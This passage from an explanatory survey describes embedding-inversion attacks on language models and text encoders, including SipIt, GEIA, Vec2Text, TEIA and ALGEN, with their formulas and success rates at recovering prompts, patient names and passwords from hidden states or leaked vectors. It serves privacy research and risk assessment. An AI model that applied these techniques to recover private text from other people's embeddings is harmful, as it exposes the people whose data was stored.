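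Experiments suggest that accidental collisions are very rare, if they happen at all. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical states in any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

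The proof does not cover encoders that read text in both directions or average the vectors of all tokens, as many search encoders do. For those encoders, the evidence that embeddings are unique comes from experiments such as those of Morris and colleagues.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also introduced an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. The attacker needs the model's parameters and the hidden state at every token position in one layer. Because each state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, the attacker can recover the tokens from left to right.

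Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the prompt is "patient has asthma". At each position, SipIt runs the model on the words recovered so far plus a candidate word and compares the resulting state with the observed one. The table shows invented distances between these two states.

| Recovered so far | "patient" | "has" | "asthma" | "gout" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
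| "patient" | 2.7 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| "patient has" | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.6 |

Only the correct word gives a distance of zero. SipIt needs at most 12 tests, although there are 64 possible three-word prompts. For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, it needs at most *T* × |*V*| tests. With 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the maximum is roughly a million tests, compared with about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts.

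The attack also works when the observed states contain small errors. In the last row, the states for "asthma" and "gout" are 0.6 apart, so SipIt still picks "asthma" if the error is less than 0.3. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that recovery succeeds whenever the error at each position is less than half the smallest gap between candidates.

SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Ten of the prompts were random token sequences, so the attack doesn't depend on guessing likely phrases. In a test on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with parameters rounded to 4 bits, it also recovered every 10-token prompt, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

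An attacker might obtain hidden states from a leaked cache, or from a server that runs part of a model for a client, as in split inference. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that storing or transmitting these states amounts to handling the user's exact words.

### A second attack on GPT-2

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) tested a different search on the smallest GPT-2 model, using 10-token prompts from web pages. SipIt checks real tokens throughout its search, whereas this method first adjusts an artificial input vector until it produces nearly the right state, then tests the real tokens whose input vectors are closest to that vector.

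With up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps also mattered, since the exact-match rate was about 84% with 2,000 steps and the original 2,000 candidates.

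On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the new method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. The new method's failures therefore come from its search procedure, not from missing information.

An attacker can also check whether the recovery worked by running each chosen token through the model and comparing the result with the observed state. The total error over a prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger when any token was wrong than when all were right.

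The tokens that failed most often were "the", commas, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the input vectors of common words lie close together, so a small error is enough to select the wrong one. They suggest that names, numbers and random passwords may be easier to recover, which would be worrying. But common words would top a list of failures even if every token were equally likely to fail, simply because they occur more often, so the comparison should use failure rates for each type of token.

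The study also states that the attack applies directly to embedding services built on GPT-type models. That is true only if the service returns a state for every token, but most return one vector for the whole passage.

### One vector for a whole passage

An attacker who has a state for every token can check each token before moving to the next, but a single vector doesn't allow this because it depends on every token at once. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10<sup>144</sup> possible passages of 32 tokens. The injectivity theorem implies that the last token's state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

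In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with a trained inverter. A small adapter network converts the last token's state into a series of input vectors for a second language model, which then writes out the text. They trained the adapter on 640,000 passages from Wikipedia and tested it on 1,000 others, each 16 tokens long.

The inverter recovered roughly half the tokens. The word-overlap score, ROUGE-1, ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B. It was 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas SipIt had recovered every token of its shorter prompts from a rounded version of that model. Accuracy fell for longer passages, although the reconstructions kept much of the meaning.

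The half of the text that Zhao and colleagues' inverter fails to recover may still be in the state, because the inverter produces its answer in one attempt and never checks it against the state. Vec2Text also starts from one vector per passage, but it does much better because it embeds each guess and uses the result to improve the next. How much an attacker recovers from one vector therefore depends heavily on whether they can test their guesses.

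### Unique codes that are hard to invert

A code can be unique to its text without being readable. Encryption, for example, gives every message its own ciphertext, but nobody can read the message without the key. Embeddings are easier to reverse than ciphertexts because similar texts tend to have similar vectors, so an attacker can tell when a guess is getting closer to the original text.

The same property creates a weakness for the attacker, because vectors that lie close together are easy to confuse. Von Strauss measures this risk by the smallest distance between the codes of any two prompts in a set:

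$$m=\min_{s\ne s'}\|F(s)-F(s')\|$$

Here *F*(*s*) is the code of prompt *s*. No two codes can become identical if each moves by less than *m*/2, but if they can move further, the closest two could meet at their midpoint.

Rounding is one way to move them. If a system rounds each of *d* numbers to the nearest multiple of δ, each number changes by at most δ/2 and the whole vector by at most √*d* × δ/2. All codes therefore remain distinct if

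$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt d}$$

For a state with 4,096 numbers, the rounding step must be less than a 64th of the smallest gap to guarantee that codes survive, though they often survive coarser rounding.

Von Strauss rounded the last-token states of several Llama and Qwen models, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. At 8 bits per number, no two prompts had identical states. At 4 bits, which allows only about 16 values per number, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 pairs of prompts with identical states, mostly in its deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical states at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's parameters rather than its states. Rounding the parameters gives a slightly different model, which can still produce a different state for every prompt.

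Even 4-bit rounding left most of the codes distinct, so compressing stored vectors is unlikely to make them anonymous. But even when codes are distinct, an attacker's search for the best match will return the wrong text if noise or rounding moves a vector closer to the code of a different passage.

Von Strauss also found that codes moved less per changed token in longer prompts, but this may reflect how the movement was measured rather than long texts being harder to tell apart. The measurement divides the distance between two codes by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the result would fall with length even if the codes stayed equally far apart. The smallest gaps between codes, relative to the size of the codes, were fairly stable across lengths.

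### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov and colleagues tested how much text a single vector can hold. For each text, they placed an adjustable vector at the start of a language model's input and optimized it until the model reproduced the text, without changing the model's parameters. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. For random words, which the model can't predict from context, the limit was 792 tokens.

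A vector of this size can hold about 3,860 tokens, according to the capacity formula. To measure how much of this capacity was used, Kuratov and colleagues subtracted the tokens the model could predict without the vector. On average, the vector accounted for 1,094 tokens of a book, or 28% of the theoretical maximum.

Later work confirms that single vectors can hold a lot of text. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports similar reconstructions with models of at least 8 billion parameters. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) used two optimized vectors to make Llama-3.1-8B produce up to 724 tokens of ordinary text all at once. Many different vectors could produce the same text. This is compatible with injectivity, which only requires different texts to have different codes.

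These experiments show how much text a vector can hold when someone who has the original deliberately packs it in. Encoders that compress text in a single pass hold much less, at most about ten tokens per vector if the reconstruction must be perfect, according to Kuratov and colleagues. Search encoders aren't trained to make their inputs recoverable, yet Vec2Text usually recovered 32 tokens exactly. Its accuracy drops sharply well before the 821-token ceiling for a typical embedding, so the size of the vector probably isn't the limit. The encoder may have discarded some of the wording of longer passages, or Vec2Text may be failing to find wording that is still there.

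## Training a model to turn embeddings back into text

As with images, an attacker who can query a text encoder can embed public text and train an inverter on the resulting pairs of texts and embeddings. The first such inverters recovered only an unordered set of words. By 2023, inverters could often recover a short passage exactly by testing each guess against the embedding and correcting it.

### From unordered words to sentences

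Song and Raghunathan trained inverters on 200,000 sentences from books and tested them on 100,000 others. Their simpler inverter made a separate yes-or-no prediction for every word in the vocabulary. With embeddings from BERT, about 90% of the words it predicted were correct, but it found only 37% of the words in the original sentences. A second inverter predicted one word at a time, taking into account the words it had already chosen. It found 59% of the words, and 60% of its predictions were correct. On embeddings from ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, the second inverter's F1 score was 74%. The score fell only to 72% when the inverter was trained on Wikipedia instead of books, so the attacker didn't need training text of the same kind as the victim's.

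They also tested a white-box attacker, who can search for words that would produce the target embedding. A direct search scored less than 1% on BERT, apparently because its many layers make the search too hard. The attack improved when it first used a linear map *M* to estimate the average of the sentence's word vectors from the embedding *e*, and then looked for a small set of words with that average:

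$$\min_{z\ge 0}\;\|V^{\top}z-M(e)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here *V* contains the vector of every word in the vocabulary, *z* contains each word's weight in the average, and the second term keeps most weights at zero. This raised the F1 score on BERT to 50%, but the trained inverter reached 60% with only black-box access. Keeping an encoder's parameters secret therefore offers little protection against inversion.

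A set of words can't distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice". Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, introduced an attack called GEIA that produces whole sentences. Its inverter is a language model with the architecture of GPT-2, which writes one token at a time. GEIA places the sentence embedding in front of the vectors for the input tokens, as if it were the first token, and trains the model to minimize

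$$L=-\sum_i \log p(w_i\mid e,w_0,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the token at position *i*. During training, the model predicts each token from the embedding and the correct earlier tokens. In an attack, it has to rely on the tokens it has written so far.

Li and colleagues tested GEIA on five encoders. Its F1 scores ranged from 53% to 63% on chat messages averaging 12 words, compared with 36% to 41% for an inverter that predicted a set of words. The gap was much smaller on Wikipedia sentences. GEIA's clearest advantage was in recovering named entities, such as people and places. It found around 40% of them in the chat messages and 15% in the Wikipedia sentences, while the older inverters never found more than 3%.

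Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, repeated these experiments and came within about 1% to 2% of GEIA's original results. The older inverters did better than they had in the original paper, so GEIA's lead over them is probably smaller than it first appeared.

GEIA often produces a paraphrase. When Morris and colleagues tested it on 32-token Wikipedia passages, it scored 47% on token F1 but only 1% on BLEU, and it recovered no passage exactly.

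### How Vec2Text works

Morris and colleagues framed inversion as a search for the text whose embedding points in the same direction as the target *e*:

$$\hat x=\arg\max_x \cos(\varphi(x),e)$$

An attacker with black-box access can calculate this score for any candidate by embedding it, but there are far too many possible passages to try them all. Vec2Text narrows the search with two trained models, one to make a first guess and the other, the corrector, to improve it. Both start from T5, a language model that takes text as input and generates text as output.

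The first model learns from paired data to give the original text a high probability given its embedding. T5 expects a series of vectors, one for each token, whereas the attacker has only one vector for the whole passage. A small network therefore expands the embedding into 16 vectors of the right size:

$$\text{EmbToSeq}(e)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1e)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The resulting guess is usually about the right subject and includes many of the right words.

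The attacker then embeds the guess. If $x^{(t)}$ is the current guess and $\hat e^{(t)}=\varphi(x^{(t)})$ is its embedding, the corrector receives four inputs:

- the target embedding, $e$
- the embedding of the guess, $\hat e^{(t)}$
- the difference between them, $e-\hat e^{(t)}$
- the tokens of the guess, $x^{(t)}$

A separate small network expands each of the three vectors into 16, so the corrector takes as input 48 vectors plus one for each token of the guess. It then generates a complete new guess, $x^{(t+1)}$, and the cycle repeats.

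The corrector could work out the difference from the other two vectors, but supplying it directly makes the remaining error explicit. In the invented three-number embeddings from earlier, "The train leaves at noon" is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The guess "The train departs at midday", with embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), gives a difference of (0.2, −0.2, 0). If the guess is instead the sentence about penicillin, with embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), the difference is (0.8, 0, −0.8). After many examples, a corrector could learn to respond to the first difference by changing the wording and to the second by changing the subject.

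Morris and colleagues ran the first model on the training passages, embedded its guesses, and trained the corrector to turn each guess into the original passage. The corrector learns to make a single correction, but an attacker can apply it repeatedly. This works partly because the corrector was trained on guesses that ranged from poor to nearly perfect.

A single chain of corrections can get stuck on a guess that is close but wrong. Sequence-level beam search reduces this risk by keeping *b* guesses at once. In each round, the corrector proposes *b* new versions of each guess, and the attacker embeds all *b*² candidates and keeps the *b* whose embeddings are closest to the target. Ordinary beam search instead ranks candidates by their probability under the language model.

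Morris and colleagues tried beam widths of up to eight. A width of eight gives up to 64 candidates per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds. At OpenAI's 2023 price of $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, embedding all 3,200 at 32 tokens each would cost about one cent, and embedding five million 70-token passages to collect training data would cost $35.

### One sentence, four guesses

The sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass shows how the corrections work. All four guesses had the right name and country, and the table shows the parts that changed.

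| Guess | Date of birth | Town | Occupation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| Second | b. 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Third | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Fourth | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first correction fixed the year and added the missing occupation. It also changed the town and the day, but both were still wrong. The next correction fixed them, leaving only a comma to correct.

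The attacker never sees the original sentence, but a cosine similarity of exactly 1 is strong evidence that the fourth guess is correct, since different texts rarely have the same embedding. The inverter is unlikely to have memorized the sentence, which came from a Wikipedia article that was new in June 2023, years after T5 was released.

### The 2023 results

Morris and colleagues attacked two encoders: GTR-base, a publicly available search encoder that runs on the user's own computer, and text-embedding-ada-002 (ada-002), a commercial service from OpenAI. They trained a separate inverter for each combination of encoder and maximum length, using Wikipedia passages for GTR-base and web passages for ada-002. The test passages came from the same collections as the training ones. The table shows the percentage of passages recovered exactly, with BLEU scores in brackets.

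| Method | GTR-base, 32 tokens | ada-002, 32 tokens | ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 0% (32) | 0% (26) | 0.6% (17) |
| 1 correction | 0% (51) | 5.2% (44) | 1.4% (30) |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% (85) | 14.8% (62) | 3.4% (44) |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0% (97) | 60.9% (83) | 8.0% (55) |

Beam search at least doubled the rate of exact matches in every column. Longer passages were much harder to recover perfectly, but token F1 was still 84% at 81 tokens, so most of the words in a typical paragraph could be recovered even though exact copies were rare.

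When Morris and colleagues generated many first guesses for each GTR-base embedding and chose the one whose embedding was closest, they recovered only 1% of passages exactly. They also trained a corrector that could edit its text but never received the embedding of its latest guess. After 50 rounds without beam search, it recovered 4.2% of passages, compared with 52.0% for a corrector that did receive it.

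The first guess mattered very little. In another test, the researchers replaced it with random tokens, the word "the" repeated 32 times, or an unrelated sentence about a motorcycle. After 20 corrections, the attack recovered between 49.8% and 52.0% of passages from these starting points, and 51.6% from the usual first guess. These rates are higher than the 40.6% in the table, although the tests used the same encoder and passage length. Results without beam search evidently vary from test to test, but by far too little to explain the effect of feedback.

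Vec2Text also worked on kinds of text it hadn't been trained on. It exactly recovered 66% of Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, BLEU was only 14.5%, although token F1 was 52%.

### Names in clinical notes

To test the attack on sensitive text, Morris and colleagues embedded hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database with GTR-base. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. The names were fake because the real ones had been removed from the database and other researchers had inserted replacements.

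Although trained only on Wikipedia, the inverter recovered 89% of full names in the clinical notes, compared with 11% from its first guess alone. It reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly, so most of its errors were outside the names. It did best on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on detailed clinical descriptions, including terms like "hypoxic".

The test is good evidence that a name can be recovered from an embedding, but the 89% figure may not apply to real patients. Vec2Text generally recovers common words more reliably than rare ones, so if the inserted names were more common than those of real patients, the test would overstate the risk to someone with an unusual name.

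### Reproducing Vec2Text and recovering passwords

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the inverters that Morris and colleagues had released. The inverters recovered 94% of 32-token passages from GTR-base and 8.1% of 81-token passages from ada-002, almost the same as the original figures. This confirms that the released inverters perform as reported, but it doesn't show that another team could train equally good ones.

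They couldn't check the 60.9% for ada-002, because Morris and colleagues never released the inverter for 32-token passages. When they used the 128-token version instead, it recovered only 4.8%. They concluded that inverters work best on passages close in length to those they were trained on. However, the same 128-token inverter had a BLEU score of 95% on Quora questions, which are even shorter. The difficulty may come partly from passages that break off mid-sentence, which would be less like the longer extracts the inverter was trained on.

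Results on other kinds of text were mixed. BLEU was 8.6% on biomedical articles, compared with 22.8% in the original paper, but 55% on claims about climate change, compared with 45%. Seputis and colleagues found signs that the original tests had used several versions of the inverter and as few as 90 passages for some datasets. The original figures are therefore less reliable for unfamiliar text than for familiar text.

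The most informative new test used passwords from a 2015 leak. The researchers embedded 1,000 passwords at each of three strength levels and tried to recover them from the embeddings. With ada-002, they recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of medium ones (such as "huevos1998") and 4% of hard ones. The hard passwords included random strings, such as "5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI", and long phrases, such as "Nijiclanevolutionteam4". The attack may have succeeded mainly on the phrases.

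The attack recovered no passwords from GTR-base embeddings. Seputis and colleagues suggest that the inverter for GTR-base had too little training data. Password length may be another reason, because the inverter was trained on 32-token passages, while easy passwords averaged 3.5 tokens. The failure therefore doesn't show that passwords can't be recovered from GTR-base embeddings. The test also embedded each password on its own, whereas a leaked password would more likely appear inside a longer message.

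### Commercial encoders in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to two encoders released since 2023, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained an inverter for each encoder on web passages of up to 128 tokens, from a collection of 8.8 million.

The test used 800 examples of each of five types of text, all 60 to 80 characters long so that length would not distort the comparison. The general instructions were requests a person might type into a chatbot. The researchers selected the health-related instructions from the same source using keywords such as "symptom" and "patient". A language model wrote the paraphrases by rewording each general instruction. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

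| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These figures are not comparable with the 92% from 2023. Even with the same encoder, GTR-base, exact matches on Wikipedia text fell from 92% to 9%. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and used no beam search, while the 2023 test used 50 corrections and a beam. Elaasar and Lopes's inverters were also trained on passages of varied lengths, and on a kind of text that was not in the test. Since beam search at least doubled exact matches in 2023, an attacker who used it and allowed more corrections could probably recover more than 47.4% of the health-related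 instructions.

The newer encoders leaked more than GTR-base in every category, so there is no sign that commercial encoders have become harder to invert. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers trained only one inverter per encoder. With 800 examples, sampling error could shift each percentage by up to about 3.5 points, which is too little to explain the gap between 47.4% and 31.6% but could explain much of the difference on code.

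Embedding size doesn't fully explain the ranking either. Embeddings from text-embedding-3-small leaked the most and have 1,536 numbers, twice as many as those from GTR-base. But GTR-base had a higher BLEU score on paraphrases than mistral-embed, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. The encoders also differ in training and architecture, so a fair test would have to compare embeddings of different sizes from one encoder.

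Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 13 hours for the first model and 48 hours for the corrector, on five professional graphics cards. The inverter then took about four seconds per text. Training has to be done only once, because the same inverter works on any unaltered embedding from that encoder, whoever owns the text.

### Inverters that don't check their guesses

Vec2Text has to query the encoder throughout the attack. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) proposed an inverter that needs the encoder only to collect training data. It works somewhat like an image diffusion model, but with masked tokens in place of noise. The model starts with 32 masked positions and, at each step, predicts the tokens at all positions at once. It can then mask its least confident predictions again and retry them. A reconstruction takes as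 few as eight passes through the model.

The embedding influences every layer of the model. Each layer normalizes its latent codes *h* by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation *s*, then rescales and shifts the result:

$$\gamma(e,t)\odot\frac{h-\mu}{s}+\beta(e,t)$$

The scale γ and the shift β depend on the target embedding *e* and on *t*, how much of the text is still masked. The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the code is multiplied by its own scale. Through γ and β, the same embedding affects the prediction of every token.

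Xiao reports that the model predicted 81.3% of tokens correctly for one encoder, Qwen3-Embedding. This figure measures accuracy on the training data and may not hold for new text, a caveat Xiao's online summary omits. The highest rate of exact matches was 13.1%. In a test with one sentence in ten languages, the average cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the target embedding was at most 0.72, well below the 1 that an exact copy would score.

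Xiao attributes the gap to the lack of feedback, which fits the experiment in which Vec2Text's corrector ran without feedback. The method would still suit an attacker who has collected paired data but can no longer query the encoder, or who wants to avoid attracting attention. It used two million training examples, whereas some newer attacks need few pairs or none.

Exact recovery is already rare at 81 tokens, so longer documents present a different problem. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to interpret embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts, which averaged 304 tokens. They wanted to make embeddings easier to understand, not to attack them. As in Rep2Text, a small adapter converts the embedding into input for the language model. The model can reconstruct the abstract, summarize it in plain language or list what two abstracts have in common, all without access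 to the original text.

The embeddings of its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to those of the originals. Vec2Text scored 0.77 after further training on similar abstracts, and 0.82 when it received a separate embedding for each section. These scores measure closeness of meaning, not exact wording, so a reconstruction could score well and still have the wrong dose or number of patients. Such a reconstruction may still be enough for an attacker who wants to know what a long document is about.

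### How much comes from the vector

An inverter also learns what ordinary text looks like, so some of its correct words may be good guesses. Researchers can estimate how many by testing a language model without the embedding. Xiao found that such a model wrote fluent text but got only 2.1% of tokens right. Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first token of each chat message and asked it to write the rest. GPT-2 recovered 13% of the words, or 23% when it could also read the earlier conversation. GEIA, which had the embedding, recovered between 60% and 72%, so most of what it recovered came from the embedding.

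Average scores can hide whether an inverter recovers details that identify someone or only common words. In one of GEIA's tests, the original question was about the population of Fresno in 2010. Seven of ten reconstructions left out Fresno, and most were about the population of "the city".

Names in Vec2Text's reconstructions show that an embedding can carry more than the general meaning of a text. In one clinical note, the inverter changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson". If it had only been filling in a plausible surname, it would more likely have produced a common one. An error this close to the original suggests that the embedding held some information about the spelling, which the inverter recovered imperfectly.

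A correct name could also come from what the encoder learned during its own training. Tragoudaras and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences from the encoders' training data, replaced the names with placeholders, and embedded the edited sentences. They then compared the probabilities that GEIA's inverter assigned to the original sentence and to a version with substitute names, and concluded that the embeddings leaked sensitive information missing from the input. But choosing between two given versions is much easier than producing the missing name, so this doesn't show that an attacker could recover it unaided.

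Passwords are a cleaner test because grammar and context give an inverter almost no help. To recover even "huevos1998", it would need a vector that carries details of the password's spelling and digits. It is harder to tell why recovery fell from 36% for easy passwords to 4% for hard ones. Familiar words and number patterns help an inverter, but the hard passwords were also about three times as long in tokens.

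The 2026 results also suggest that familiar language makes inversion easier. Many health questions follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which leave only a few words for the inverter to recover from the vector. The inverters did worse on paraphrases that made the same request in less standard wording. In one example, a question about strategies for managing "a distributed engineering team" became one about best practices for managing "a remote team".

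Code was the hardest type of text to reconstruct. The inverter for text-embedding-3-small failed even on a one-line function that adds two numbers, which was shorter than the snippets in the main test. Its output was a function with different variable names that ended in "return return". An inverter trained on web passages has had little training on code, and one wrong symbol can stop a program from working. The low scores may therefore reflect the inverter's training more than any loss of information in the embedding. Training an inverter on code would help settle this, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't do so. They also didn't run their inverters without the target embedding, so their results can't separate the embedding's contribution from that of the inverter's training.

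An attacker who can query the encoder can test an inverter's guesses, so it matters less whether a guess came from the embedding or from the inverter's knowledge of ordinary language. Suppose an inverter proposes "allergic to penicillin" only because the phrase is common. The attacker can embed that version and another with "aspirin", then compare their distances to the target embedding to help choose between them. Without access to the encoder, the attacker can't make this check, and a fluent reconstruction may contain a diagnosis or a name that was never in the original.

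## Inverting embeddings with little knowledge of the encoder

Vec2Text works only if the attacker knows which encoder produced the stolen vectors and can query it freely, as Elaasar and Lopes assume. A thief who copies a vector database may have neither advantage. Newer attacks work without queries, without pairs of texts and embeddings, or without both.

These attacks recover less text than Vec2Text does at its best, and their results are easy to misread because "success" can mean several things. It can mean that an attack produced a vector close to the original embedding, or a text whose embedding is close to it. It can also mean that the attack recovered the topic, such as a promotion at work, or the words. A close embedding doesn't guarantee that the topic or the words are right.

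### Imitating the encoder with a surrogate

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, considered an attacker who has a few thousand leaked documents with their embeddings, but doesn't know the encoder and can't query it. Their attack, TEIA, builds a surrogate for the victim's encoder by adding a linear adapter to a public one. Training adjusts the adapter to minimize

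$$\text{MSE}(E_V,E_S)+\frac{1}{N^2}\|Q_V-Q_S\|_F^2$$

where $E_V$ and $E_S$ are the victim's and the surrogate's embeddings of the same *N* documents, MSE is the mean squared error, and $Q_V$ and $Q_S$ contain the cosine similarity between every two documents. The first term makes the surrogate place each document where the victim's encoder would. The second preserves the similarities between documents.

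The attacker can query the surrogate without limit. TEIA uses it to embed a large public collection, then trains a GEIA-style inverter on those embeddings and the leaked pairs. As in a GAN, TEIA also trains a discriminator to distinguish the surrogate's embeddings from the victim's, and trains the surrogate to produce embeddings that the discriminator misclassifies.

With 8,000 leaked pairs, TEIA's reconstructions had ROUGE-L scores of 10% to 22% across three encoders and three kinds of text. An inverter trained on the leaked pairs alone scored 5% to 15%. ChatGPT rated the relevance of TEIA's reconstructions to the originals at 0.37 to 0.45 out of 1. The attack therefore recovers part of the topic but few of the words.

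In a test on questions and answers from Wikipedia, the discriminator helped when only 500 pairs had leaked but made no clear difference with 8,000. The choice of public encoder also made little difference. Building the surrogate from the victim's own encoder changed the similarity between reconstructions and originals by less than two percentage points, so an attacker with enough leaked pairs gains little from knowing which encoder the victim uses.

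The paper's most alarming result comes from hospital notes. With 4,000 leaked pairs, TEIA recovered 99% of patients' ages and 79% of diseases, compared with 8% and 19% for the inverter trained on leaked pairs alone. Clinical notes are formulaic, which makes them easier to reconstruct, but there is reason to doubt these figures. The researchers had enlarged the leaked set by asking a language model to reword its documents, apparently by no more than two words, and the published reconstructions look like such rewordings. One reproduces "cardiomyopathy of 45-50% with pcm/icd" exactly but changes "history" to "past". An inverter working from the embedding would more likely get the common word right and garble the abbreviations. The test notes may have overlapped with the leaked ones, so the result needs replication.

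### Fitting a linear map

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the number of pairs to about 1,000. Their attacker first trains a decoder to turn the embeddings of a public encoder back into text, using 150,000 public sentences. This step doesn't involve the victim, so the attacker can reuse the decoder against any encoder. The attacker then embeds the leaked texts with the public encoder and finds the matrix *W* that best converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's:

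$$\min_W\sum_{i=1}^{b}\|e_A^i-e_V^iW\|^2,\qquad W=(E_V^{\top}E_V)^{-1}E_V^{\top}E_A$$

The rows of $E_V$ and $E_A$ are the victim's and the attacker's embeddings of the *b* leaked texts. To invert a stolen vector, the attacker multiplies it by *W* and feeds the result to the decoder.

An invented example with two-number embeddings and three leaked texts shows the calculation.

| Text | Victim's embedding | Attacker's embedding | Victim's embedding times *W* |
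|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 1.1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.9, 0.1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−0.7, 1.3) | (−0.8, 1.2) |

The formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}-0.7&2.3\\-1.7&1.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&1.1\\-0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is roughly a quarter turn anticlockwise. No matrix fits all three texts exactly, but this one misses each number by only 0.1. A stolen vector (2, 1), whose text the attacker has never seen, becomes (−0.7, 2.3).

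If there are fewer pairs than numbers in an embedding, many matrices fit the pairs perfectly and the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. The attacker can then use the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest matrix that fits. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072 numbers, yet ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L of 41% against it with 1,000 pairs. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a defence against this kind of alignment, reports that linear maps extract useful information with far fewer pairs than a full fit would need, and that there is no threshold below which records are safe.

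A single leaked pair is probably not enough for even a partly successful attack, although Chen and colleagues describe it as enough because ROUGE-L was already about 10%. With only text 1 from the example, *W* would turn (2, 1) into (0, 2) and (1, 3) into (0, 1). Every stolen vector becomes a multiple of the same attacker's vector, so the decoder can hardly distinguish one document from another. Random embeddings scored 7%, which an inverter can get by writing common words. The ROUGE-L above 20% with 30 pairs is better evidence that few pairs suffice.

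The table shows results with 1,000 pairs, first when the decoder was trained on the same kind of web text as the victim's, then when the victim's texts came from a different collection, MS MARCO. The cosine similarity compares the converted vector with the attacker's own embedding of the true text. BLEU-2 counts sequences of one or two words.

| Encoder and victim's text | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-L | BLEU-2 |
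|---|---|---|---|
| T5, same kind | 0.95 | 46% | 34% |
| T5, different | 0.93 | 22% | 6% |
| GTR, same kind | 0.89 | 38% | 26% |
| GTR, different | 0.84 | 15% | 2% |
| ada-002, same kind | 0.93 | 41% | 29% |
| ada-002, different | 0.91 | 19% | 5% |

The vectors matched almost as well on the unfamiliar collection, but the reconstructed texts lost most of the original word sequences. Harder texts explain part of the drop, since ROUGE-L for T5 was only 29% even with a decoder trained on MS MARCO. Chen and colleagues identify the decoder as the bottleneck. It reached only 54% on the attacker's own embeddings, which need no conversion.

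The attack recovered names and numbers less accurately than ordinary words. On familiar web text, F1 scores were 20% to 24% for named entities overall, 28% to 34% for organizations and 11% to 15% for dates. When the victim's text was in French and the attacker's decoder was trained on English, the output was often an English translation. This lowers the word-overlap scores but could suit an attacker who doesn't read French.

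### Searching with queries instead of pairs

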